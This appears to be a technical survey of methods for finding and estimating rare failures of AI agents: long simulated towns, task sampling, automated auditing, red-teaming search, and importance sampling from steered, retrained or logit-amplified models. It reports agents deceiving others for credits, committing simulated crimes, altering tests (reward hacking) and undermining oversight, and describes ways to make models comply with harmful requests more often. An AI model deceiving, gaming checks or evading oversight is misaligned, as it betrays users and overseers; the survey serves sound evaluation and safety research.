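*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, far longer than most tests of AI agents. The paper describes the days as real time in one place and as simulated time in another. Each town had more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and its agents kept memories and could propose rules and vote on them. They received live news and weather, and died if they ran out of energy. The towns had the same starting conditions and differed only in the models behind the agents. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models.

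| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | Thefts, assaults and arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | None |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | Rapid rise until all the agents had died, within four days |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | Almost steady rise for the full 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rapid rise, then a plateau |

The counts cover only acts carried out with dedicated tools. Claude's town had no such crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 verified cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming it had none when the records showed it had some.

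The paper reports that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week and that the broad outcomes were essentially fixed by then. It suggests that an early warning system is feasible, but it does not test forecasts from the first few days against new runs. Such a forecast could fail, since extending the early trend would have given roughly the right number of crimes in Gemini's town but far too many in the mixed town.

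Akkil and colleagues also conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. When all ten agents ran on Grok, 4.6 per cent of their actions broke an explicit rule, compared with 0.4 per cent of Grok agents' actions in the mixed town. For Gemini agents, the rate was 5.3 per cent on their own and 4.2 per cent in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations on their own and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town.

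This comparison is weaker than it looks because the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The all-Grok town also lasted four days while the mixed one ran for 15, so differences between early and late behaviour may account for part of the gap. Individual agents also varied widely. Two of the mixed town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 violations, and the third committed three.

For an evaluator looking for rare regimes, the main limitation is the small number of runs. Each town ran several times and reached the same broad outcome each time, but the paper gives figures for only one run of each. Several runs can show what a town usually does, but they give almost no information about behaviour that occurs in one run out of a hundred.

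### Simulated figures for drift

Some published figures on late failures come from simulations rather than measurements. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, and states that tests of fewer than 50 turns capture only 25 per cent of eventual cases. Both figures come from 847 simulated workflows, with drift defined by a stability index that Rath devised. They are projections from a model of how agents might behave, although the paper calls them "our data" in places. The 25 per cent figure seems to restate an assumption or output of that model, since a quarter of its simulated onsets fall before interaction 52.

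In the same simulation, drift speeds up over time. The stability index falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first, and by 0.19 points between interactions 300 and 400. An evaluator could use this pattern to check whether a planned set of rollouts would detect that kind of drift. The simulation isn't evidence that real agents drift at that speed, or that 50 turns is too short for any particular system.

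### Starting late in a rollout

If the early steps are uneventful, an evaluator can avoid repeating them by running the system once to step 2,000, saving everything, and starting many new rollouts from that point. In the running case with a delayed regime, one rollout of 2,000 steps leaves enough budget for 196 continuations of 500 steps. Together they give 98,000 steps in which the regime can start, with a 14 per cent chance of missing it.

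However, all 196 share one history. If the regime depends on something that happens in only a few histories, such as a particular mistake in the first thousand steps, the evaluator will probably have saved a state without it. Saving ten states from ten separate rollouts is safer, but it uses 20,000 steps before the search begins. The remaining 80,000 steps give 1.6 expected entries, the same as ten uninterrupted rollouts of 10,000 steps. The evaluator saves more steps when the saved states already exist, for example from earlier tests or monitored use.

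Short continuations also leave later behaviour untested. A continuation that starts at step 2,000 and runs for 500 steps cannot reveal a regime that begins at step 3,000. The result also applies only to rollouts that reach the saved state. If half of all rollouts finish before step 2,000, a 2 per cent entry rate among the continuations corresponds to 1 per cent of all rollouts over those 500 steps.

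Restoring a state accurately can be difficult because the evaluator may need to restore files, running programs, stored notes and the condition of outside services, as well as the text, which is easy to copy. OpenAI warns that its replays may not repeat the original misaligned action, because the model's choices are random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without the misaligned action is therefore weak evidence that a fix has worked, unless many replays of the unfixed system show the behaviour.

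Instead of running a long rollout, an evaluator can write a long history and give it to the model as if it had already happened. This takes less compute and makes it easy to test a full context or a particular sequence of events. But the history may lack the small habits and errors that would have built up in a real rollout, because the model did not produce it. It may also mention files that do not exist, or look artificial enough to change the model's behaviour. If the history already contains the unwanted behaviour, the model may continue it, and the evaluator will have created the regime the test was meant to find. Because of these problems, the measured frequency is not the rate at which the regime would arise on its own.

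Real conversations, such as those in OpenAI's deployment study, avoid some of these problems. But the earlier replies in that study came from whichever model the users had been talking to, so a regime that the model under test builds up gradually through its own replies might not appear.

An evaluator can check any of these shortcuts against a few complete long rollouts. If the entry rate between steps 2,000 and 2,500 is similar in the full rollouts and in those started late, the shortcut is more credible. A very rare regime will have too few entries to compare, so the evaluator will have to compare more common behaviour, such as how often the agent repeats a failed command.

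### Tasks that last long enough

A rollout lasts only as long as the agent has something to do, and capable agents finish many existing test tasks quickly. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has a related problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

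The uncertainty was already large before the notice. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because there are few very long tasks and the model can do nearly all the tasks in the set.

These figures measure task difficulty, not rollout length. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person 16 hours may therefore give a much shorter rollout than an evaluator needs. Long tasks are also slow to run. METR makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these take about a day, but restarts, repairs and checks usually extend the process to at least one to two weeks.

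METR has since extended its tests. It published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work.

Evaluators could also join many short tasks into one long session. This fills the context easily, but METR does not regard 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the work can be split into independent pieces. Its example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. With unrelated short tasks, evaluators might find a regime that depends on the amount of text in the context, but they could easily miss one that starts only after an agent has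 spent thousands of steps failing at the same problem.

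## Choosing starting points

An evaluator with 200 rollouts could run 200 different tasks once each, or 20 tasks ten times each. The better choice depends on how much the probability of the regime varies between starting points, and on whether the evaluator wants to find the regime or measure it.

### Breadth and repetition

Suppose that 2 per cent of starting points are susceptible, that a rollout from a susceptible start shows the regime 30 per cent of the time, and that the other starts never show it. A rollout from a randomly chosen start then has a 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6 per cent chance of showing the regime. Running 200 different starts once each finds it with probability

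1 − 0.994^200 ≈ 0.70.

With 20 starts run ten times each, a susceptible start would almost certainly show the regime, since all ten rollouts miss it only 0.7^10 of the time, or about 3 per cent. But the 20 starts will often include no susceptible one. The chance of finding the regime is

1 − [1 − 0.02 × (1 − 0.7^10)]^20 ≈ 0.32.

Both plans give 1.2 sightings on average, but the plan with 20 starts usually gives none and occasionally gives several from the same task. The table compares this case with one in which every start has the same 0.6 per cent rate.

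| Starts × rollouts from each | Chance of finding the regime if 2% of starts are susceptible | Chance if every start has the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 × 2 | 64% | 70% |
| 40 × 5 | 49% | 70% |
| 20 × 10 | 32% | 70% |
| 10 × 20 | 18% | 70% |

In the first case, it is better to use many different starts, because a clean rollout is evidence that its start is not susceptible. After one clean rollout, the chance that another from the same start shows the regime falls from 0.6 to 0.42 per cent, and after ten it is about 0.02 per cent. The chance for a rollout from a new start is still 0.6 per cent. If using a new start requires no extra resources, repeating an old one is never the better way to discover a regime.

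### When to repeat

Repetition is useful for measurement. Single rollouts from 200 random starts cannot distinguish the two cases in the table, because one observation per group gives little information about variation within the group, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of sampling methods. Rerunning a start that produced the regime can distinguish them. With ten reruns, the regime appears at least once 97 per cent of the time if the start has a 30 per cent rate, but only 6 per cent if the rate is 0.6 per cent.

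Fifty reruns would measure a 30 per cent rate with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. Fifty responses are too few for rare failures, since a prompt with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 60 per cent chance of showing none in that many. To measure the average rate over all starts, it is again better to sample more starts than to rerun the same ones, because repeated rollouts from one start give partly the same information.

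Repeating runs from the same starts can also be the better way to find a regime when distinct starts are scarce. An evaluator with only 20 tasks has an 11 per cent chance of finding the regime by running each task once, and a 32 per cent chance by running each ten times. Further repeats barely raise the chance, because there is a 67 per cent chance that none of the 20 tasks is susceptible.

New starts may also take a lot of work to build. Suppose building an environment takes as much effort as ten rollouts. Effort equal to 200 rollouts then covers either 18 environments run once each, with a 10 per cent chance of success, or 13 environments run five times each, with a 20 per cent chance. Repetition helps most when every start has the same low rate, as in the running case. Running one environment 190 times would find that regime 85 per cent of the time, while running 18 environments once each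 would find it about one time in six.

### Wording, tasks and environments

Two hundred rewordings of one request may amount to a single starting point, because susceptibility may depend on the task rather than the wording. If it depends on the environment (the files, tools and permissions around the agent), even different tasks in the same environment amount to one starting point.

Evaluators rarely know which of these factors matters, so they should vary all of them together. For example, ten kinds of task, five environments and four styles of instruction make 200 combinations. One rollout of each gives every kind of task 20 rollouts and every environment 40. If one environment triggers the regime 10 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in those 40 rollouts is about 99 per cent. If the regime also depends on one kind of task, only four rollouts meet both conditions,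 and the chance falls to 34 per cent.

The evaluator must also decide how many rollouts to give each kind of task. If the rollouts match the mix of ordinary use, the overall rate is easy to estimate, but a kind of task that makes up 1 per cent of use gets only two of 200 rollouts. Dividing the rollouts equally among ten kinds of task would give it 20. This is better for discovery, but the evaluator must then weight the results by each kind's share of ordinary use to estimate the overall rate.

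### A shallow pass, then a deeper one

Evaluators can run new starts until one shows the regime, then use some of the remaining rollouts to repeat that start, rather than fixing the number of repeats in advance. The chance of discovery stays at 70 per cent because no rollouts are used for repeats before the regime is found. When estimating how often that start shows the regime, evaluators should exclude the original hit, because it is the reason they chose that start.

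If the new starts run out first, the evaluator has to choose among starts that have shown no failures so far. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested whether a prompt's content can guide this choice. The study used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark with risk categories drawn from regulations and policies. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered each prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times.

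The overall share of unsafe responses hardly changed between the two runs, rising from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent for Qwen and staying at 0.63 per cent for Gemma. But of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe response in Qwen's first run, 790 produced at least one in the deeper run. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 did.

To rank the clean prompts, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. They added 35 simple features of the text, such as its length and punctuation. Using only the results of the first pass, they trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict unsafe responses. They scored each prompt with a classifier that had not been trained on any prompts with the same intent. They selected the highest-scoring tenth of the clean prompts and checked how many had failed in the deeper run.

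Among Qwen's top 493 prompts, 201 (41 per cent) had failed, compared with 16 per cent of all the clean prompts. That is 2.54 times the rate expected from random choice. For Gemma, 40 of the top 561 had failed, which is 1.87 times the random rate. The table compares several ways of choosing the tenth.

| Ranking method | Gain over random choice, Qwen | Gain over random choice, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
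| Longest prompts first | 0.82× | 1.64× |
| Similarity to the five nearest prompts that failed | 2.40× | 1.68× |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31× | 1.82× |
| Logistic regression on embedding and text | 1.63× | 1.54× |
| Decision trees on embedding and text | 2.54× | 1.87× |
| Decision trees on all features | 2.50× | 2.06× |

The simple similarity rules did almost as well as the trained classifier, and the paper does not test whether the differences are more than chance. The rules are also more practical for an evaluator with 200 rollouts, because one or two hits are enough to start looking at similar tasks, whereas the classifier was trained on 771 failing prompts for Qwen and 84 for Gemma.

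The selected tenth contained only 25 per cent of Qwen's hidden failures and 19 per cent of Gemma's. The follow-up also took about 74,000 responses for Qwen, more than twice as many as the first pass, because it sampled 493 prompts 150 times each.

Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge, whose labels matched a human's on 80 per cent of 200 responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000, about 14 per cent of harmless prompts will have at least one false alarm in 150 responses. The classifier was trained on the same judge's labels, so it may partly predict where the judge makes mistakes.

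Evaluators can also revise their choice after every rollout. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) does this with records of 824 trials in which an agent handled 70 airline-booking scenarios. The method keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. It draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by a score for how serious a failure would be, and runs the scenario with the highest result. This technique, Thompson sampling, favours scenarios where the agent has failed before but still tries those whose failure rate is uncertain. The paper also uses task features, such as whether a payment is involved, to predict failures in scenarios not yet run.

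With 50 trials, the method reached 86 per cent of the highest possible severity-weighted count of failures. Equal allocation reached 25 per cent, partly because it used a third of its trials on scenarios that never failed. A simpler rule, which usually picked the scenario with the highest product of severity and observed failure rate, reached 82 per cent.

Equal allocation produced roughly 22 failures in 50 trials in this test, so the method had many examples to learn from. It would have far fewer with a regime that appears once in 100 rollouts. The failure count also gives full credit each time the same scenario fails again, so it suits an evaluator who wants more examples of a known problem better than one who wants to find a new one. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

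### Failures that follow a pattern

These methods work only if failures have something in common. Kim and colleagues give detailed evidence of such patterns in school mathematics problems in their paper on "five-nines" reliability (ICML 2026). They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by changing the names and numbers.

A single value often accounted for most of a model's errors. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors came when the water term in the ratio was 1. The model kept adding an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons. In another problem, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's errors came when one of the fractions was 2/7.

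The researchers exploited these patterns with the *cross-entropy method*, which first chooses every value equally often, then after each round raises the probability of the values that appeared in the problems the model got wrong. After ten rounds, the researchers mixed in some draws from the original distribution so that every version could still appear, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

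Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite needed 156 times fewer samples for the same precision on one template but showed almost no reduction on another. Most reductions were more than twofold. The 156-fold reduction also depended on how Kim and colleagues defined a failure. They had the model answer each problem several times and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong. That reduction came with 16 answers per problem. With four answers on the same template, it was only 1.06-fold.

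Majority voting removes many chance errors but leaves those that an input causes repeatedly. Evaluating single rollouts doesn't remove chance errors this way, so the savings would probably be smaller. The paper says the method may work less well without voting, or when failures are spread over many inputs.

The method also needs failures to learn from, and a round without any leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kim and colleagues used at least 500 problems per round, or 5,000 over ten rounds. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 (five nines reliability), 5,000 evenly chosen problems have about a 5 per cent chance of including a failure. On the template for which the paper compares all three models, the measured failure rates were much higher, between 0.025 and 0.061 per cent. An evaluator with 200 rollouts could still borrow the idea by building tasks from adjustable parts and checking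 whether the first few hits share a value for any part.

### Searching for new starting points

A fixed list of tasks covers only what its writers thought of, so evaluators also use AI models to invent new ones. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to investigate, and an auditor model creates a scenario, sends messages to the model under test and makes up the results of that model's tool calls. According to Anthropic, the auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts so researchers can read the most worrying ones first. With 111 instructions, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other unwanted behaviour across 14 models.

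Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes intended to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that version 3.0 lets researchers adjust the auditor and the model under test separately.

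Other tools have narrower aims. Bloom, which *ANCHOR* (2026) describes as a complement to Petri, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. The ANCHOR auditor plays a malicious user, a role that existing auditors often refuse or perform badly.

One way to test an auditor is to give it models with known problems. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the researchers trained into it. The most successful auditing agents had tools for questioning a model without looking inside it, but the tools' effectiveness varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. An auditor's failure to find a problem is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

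### Existence and frequency

When a search finds a case, the evaluator learns that the regime exists but not how often ordinary use reaches it, because the search selects for extreme cases. For example, the scenario generator in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) writes a conflict between efficiency and safety, scores its intensity, and rewrites the story until the score passes a threshold. The failure rate in these scenarios therefore applies to unusually intense conflicts, which ordinary users may seldom pose.

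An auditor that can roll back a conversation creates a similar problem. If it abandons the branches in which the model behaved well, the final transcript shows the worst of several attempts rather than the result of a single trial.

The results also depend on what the auditor knows. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. It tested four pairings of auditor and target, usually with 20 rollouts per pairing and condition. Giving the auditor transcripts of the same target on a related benchmark raised the average score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Giving it only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase instead lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one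 pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.

The target model was the same within each pairing, so these differences came from the test. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance, so the size of the problem may depend on the behaviour.

To estimate from a found case how often a regime occurs, the evaluator needs to know which features of the case matter and how common they are in ordinary use. The evaluator can remove one feature at a time and rerun the case to see whether the regime still appears. Suppose the only features needed are a failing test and a deadline, which occur together in 1 of every 2,000 real tasks, and that 30 per cent of such tasks lead to the regime. This combination then accounts for about 1.5 cases per 10,000 tasks. Other combinations could also lead to the regime, and a search for extreme cases does not measure how many there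 are. Forecasts that extrapolate from the worst prompts also need a sample that represents ordinary use.

### When a search keeps finding the same failure

A search that learns from its successes can become stuck on one kind of failure. If an evaluator sees an agent alter a test and then tries only similar coding tasks, the search may find dozens of altered tests but never reach a different regime that begins during a long email exchange. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search with a single harmfulness score can repeatedly select the same family of attacks.

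Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in a model trained to attack another model and rewarded only for success. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same goal. After 24 updates to the attacker, variety had fallen to between 61 and 63 per cent of its original level in all three runs, while the typical success rate in training had risen from about 4 to 40 per cent.

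In two of the runs, variety rose by as much as 41 and 66 per cent before it fell, so an early check would have missed the fall. The result comes from one pair of models, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the exact figures are less certain than their close agreement suggests.

One remedy is to reward novelty as well as success. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several such methods, including rewards for attacks that differ from earlier ones. But rewarding novelty can make training less stable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a term for variety helped in one setting and made training collapse in another.

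*Quality-diversity* search keeps the best example of each type instead of the best overall. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divided prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect each request was and how much authority the user claimed. The search repeatedly altered a stored prompt and kept the new version if it fell in an empty cell or drew a more harmful response than the prompt already in its cell.

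With 15,000 queries on Llama-3-8B, Munshi and colleagues' method found harmful responses in 370 cells, compared with 291 for the best rival. On GPT-OSS-20B, the rival filled 63 per cent of the grid and their method 36 per cent, but their method found harmful responses in twice as many cells (146, compared with 73). The grid sorts requests by how users word them rather than by what the model does in response, so one behaviour could fill hundreds of cells, and there may be far fewer than 370 regimes. An evaluator looking for new regimes would do better to define the cells by the agent's actions, such as which tools it uses and what it does after an error.

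A simpler safeguard is to start some of the rollouts from points chosen at random. If the evaluator did this with 100 of the 200 rollouts, those alone would still give a 45 per cent chance of finding the regime in the opening example. Random starts can also reveal failures unlike any already known, and they give an estimate of frequency that the search has not distorted.

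## Sampling from an altered model and correcting for it

Searching over starting points can find tasks that bring out the regime in the unmodified model. An evaluator can also alter the model so that the regime becomes common, run the altered version, and correct the results for the change. When this works, it shows how often the unmodified model enters the regime, with far fewer rollouts than counting would take.

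### Weighting each result

Let p(x) be the probability that the unmodified model produces a particular rollout x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge finds the regime in x, and 0 if not. The rate the evaluator wants is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible rollouts. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

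The right-hand side is an average over rollouts from the altered model. The evaluator therefore draws n rollouts from q, weights each by w = p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights of those that show the regime, and divides by n. This is *importance sampling*, and its estimate is correct on average.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could choose, so an evaluator who can see these probabilities can calculate a rollout's weight by multiplying the ratios for all its tokens. The probabilities of tool outputs and users' replies cancel out if these depend on the model's actions in the same way under the original and altered models.

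Suppose a model gives an unwanted reply once in 10,000 times and an altered version does so once in 5. If the alteration makes every unwanted reply 2,000 times as likely, each has a weight of 1/2,000. Among 200 replies from the altered model, about 40 are unwanted, and the estimate is

40 × (1/2,000) / 200 = 1/10,000.

The relative error is about 14 per cent. Direct sampling would need 500,000 replies to match it.

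### Behaviour that the altered model misses

The saving in rollouts depends on the alteration raising the frequency of every form of the behaviour by a similar factor. This condition fails, for example, if the unwanted replies are either blatant or disguised and the alteration makes only the blatant ones more common.

| Form of unwanted reply | Probability in the unmodified model | Probability in the altered model | Weight |
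|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Disguised | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 2 |

The true rate is still 1 in 10,000. But 200 replies from the altered model will contain about 40 blatant replies and almost certainly no disguised ones, so the estimate will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. There is a 0.8 per cent chance that a disguised reply turns up, which would raise the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many such tests, but nearly every individual test is misleading. The usual low estimate also looks precise, because it rests on 40 hits with equal weights. The method's real relative error is about 890 per cent, worse than the 710 per cent from 200 replies by the unmodified model.

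Formally, q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x)h(x) is. If the altered model could never write a disguised reply, the estimate would settle at 0.00002 however many replies the evaluator drew. Sampling settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely tokens can break this condition without anyone noticing. The estimate in the example fails even though the condition is met, so in practice the altered model has to produce every important form of the behaviour fairly often.

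Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. The squared relative error of the estimate is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the probability that the altered model shows the behaviour, and χ² measures how unevenly the alteration has raised its different forms. In the opening example r is 0.2 and χ² is zero. With the disguised replies, χ² is about 3,200.

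Evaluators often check the weights by calculating the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw².

This equals the number of rollouts if all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. Calculated over the hits alone, it shows how many of them the estimate effectively depends on. But it doesn't account for behaviour that never appeared. In the example with disguised replies, it would be about 40 in nearly every test. Yang and colleagues therefore use it as a rough guide and warn that a high value doesn't prove good coverage.

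### Single tokens

The first work on language models studied a much simpler event. Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random text to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 model runs, so direct sampling would nearly always have found nothing. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), summarises the results.

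The researchers compared two families of methods. Importance sampling changed the random inputs, because the models were deterministic. One version raised the probability of each input token separately, according to how strongly it pushed the model towards the target. Another altered the text one token at a time in a random walk, which let it exploit combinations of tokens.

*Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of the tail would produce the target token. This requires no examples of the event. The better version splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent, so n samples can be recombined into n² artificial ones.

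Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. The random walk was the best method on the larger models, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in them. ARC still sees a use for extrapolation where no search could succeed, as with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

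ARC acknowledges that single tokens are unrealistic, because a developer could block a dangerous one. The behaviour its researchers worry about probably involves long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world.

### Steering a model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, moved from single tokens to whole replies. They shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour, which requires access to the model's weights. A stronger shift produces the behaviour more often but takes the altered model further from the original, so the importance weights become more uneven. To limit this, they blended the two models' token probabilities and returned to the unmodified model after the opening tokens of a reply. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method, which Kim and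 colleagues used to find failure-prone mathematics problems.

The main test used 313 harmful requests and five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 per cent got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling with 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with these direct counts. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method is 10 to 20 times more efficient overall, and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

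The evidence is weaker when harmful replies are rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct count from 10,000 replies would find one harmful reply on average, so it can't confirm an estimate closely. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful reply, and importance sampling may be least accurate on these. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling in practice.

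A precise estimate for one prompt may also not hold for a similar one. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent.

### Retraining a model

Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and then uses the copy as q. There are no examples of the event at first, so a separate score guides the training. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for example, the score might reward the deletion command alone. A score that is too broad wastes samples on near misses, but a score that is too narrow is more dangerous because the copy may rarely produce the event in some of the ways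 it can happen. The training also penalises the copy for departing from the original at each token, and adjusts the penalty according to the effective sample size.

The researchers could check their estimates down to 1 in a billion because they chose events whose probabilities can be measured another way. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. At each position, they recorded the probability that this token would come next, and they added up these probabilities until the token first appeared. Every output contributes to the measurement, even if the token never appears. An evaluator could use this technique, with only the unmodified model, to estimate the probability of a regime that always opens with the same command.

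For tokens with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs, about 1,100 samples brought 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. Including training compute, the saving was still about 950-fold.

Training makes the method a poor choice for more common events, because each event needs its own altered copy of the model, trained on 38,400 outputs. One event, three words appearing in a set order, had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Estimating that probability took 256 samples after training, compared with 29,000 by direct sampling, but with training included the method used more than twice as much compute. In the running example, where 1 rollout in 100 enters the regime, 38,400 rollouts would be 192 times the entire budget.

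### Amplifying the difference between two versions

Steering and retraining both assume that the evaluator knows which behaviour to look for. An evaluator who doesn't can instead compare two versions of a model, such as one from before safety training and one from after it, and exaggerate whatever changed. Aranguri and McGrath introduced this technique, *logit-diff amplification*, in August 2025. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities.)

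Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write the amplified model as

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z,

where u is a possible next token, M is the model before the training and N the model after it. Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, setting it to 0 gives M, and positive values go beyond M, away from the trained model. Suppose M chooses some token 1 per cent of the time and training has cut this to 0.1 per cent. With α at 1 the probability is about 9 per cent, and with α at 2 it is about 51 per cent. If the evaluator suspects that training introduced a problem instead of suppressing one, the two models swap places.

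In the running case, 40 rollouts of the unmodified model have a 33 per cent chance of including the regime. If amplification made the entry rate ten times higher, the chance would be 98 per cent. Amplification would help much less if the difference between the two versions was mostly unrelated to the regime, and the evaluator can't know in advance whether this is so.

The frequency of a behaviour in the amplified model does not estimate any property of the original, because it depends on the α the evaluator chose. Strong amplification can also produce behaviour that the original would almost never show.

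### Extrapolating along a path

An evaluator can also measure how often a behaviour occurs at several strengths of alteration and extend the trend back to the unmodified model, instead of weighting each result. Pernice and Aranguri call this Logit Path Extrapolation in a forum post of May 2026, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a variant that refuses far fewer requests, and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. When the compliance rate was below about 50 per cent, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the blend approached the original model.

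Suppose the rate is 10 per cent when the blend is 40 per cent original, and 1 per cent when it is 60 per cent original. Extending a straight line through these points on a log scale gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. If the line actually became twice as steep above 60 per cent, the true rate would be 1 in a million, and we could not detect the error from the measurements.

The "30×" in the title refers to how well the method sorts prompts, not how accurately it estimates rates. The researchers took requests that the model had refused in all of 100 tries, and separated those with at least one compliance in 100,000 tries from those with none. They then measured how reliably each method ranked the first group above the second. Their method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. A method could do well on this test even if all its estimated rates were ten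 times too high. The post also reports that the method clearly outperformed importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison drew from the less safe variant at full strength, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even.

Reichherzer and colleagues also extrapolate, but from one level of amplification instead of several. Their method first generates outputs at many values of α, without judging them, and measures how far each amplified model has moved from M. It uses these measurements to pick a value of α at which failures are probably common but still rising steadily. The evaluator then judges 1,024 outputs at that value and calculates the failure rate and its slope.

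The slope can come from a single batch because the failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing outputs y. Differentiating this sum and dividing by P(α) gives

slope of log P(α) = average, over the failures, of the slope of log p_α(y).

The two models' token probabilities are enough to calculate the slope for each output. If the rate at the chosen level α* is P* and the slope there is s, the estimated rate at another level β is P* × exp[(β − α*)s].

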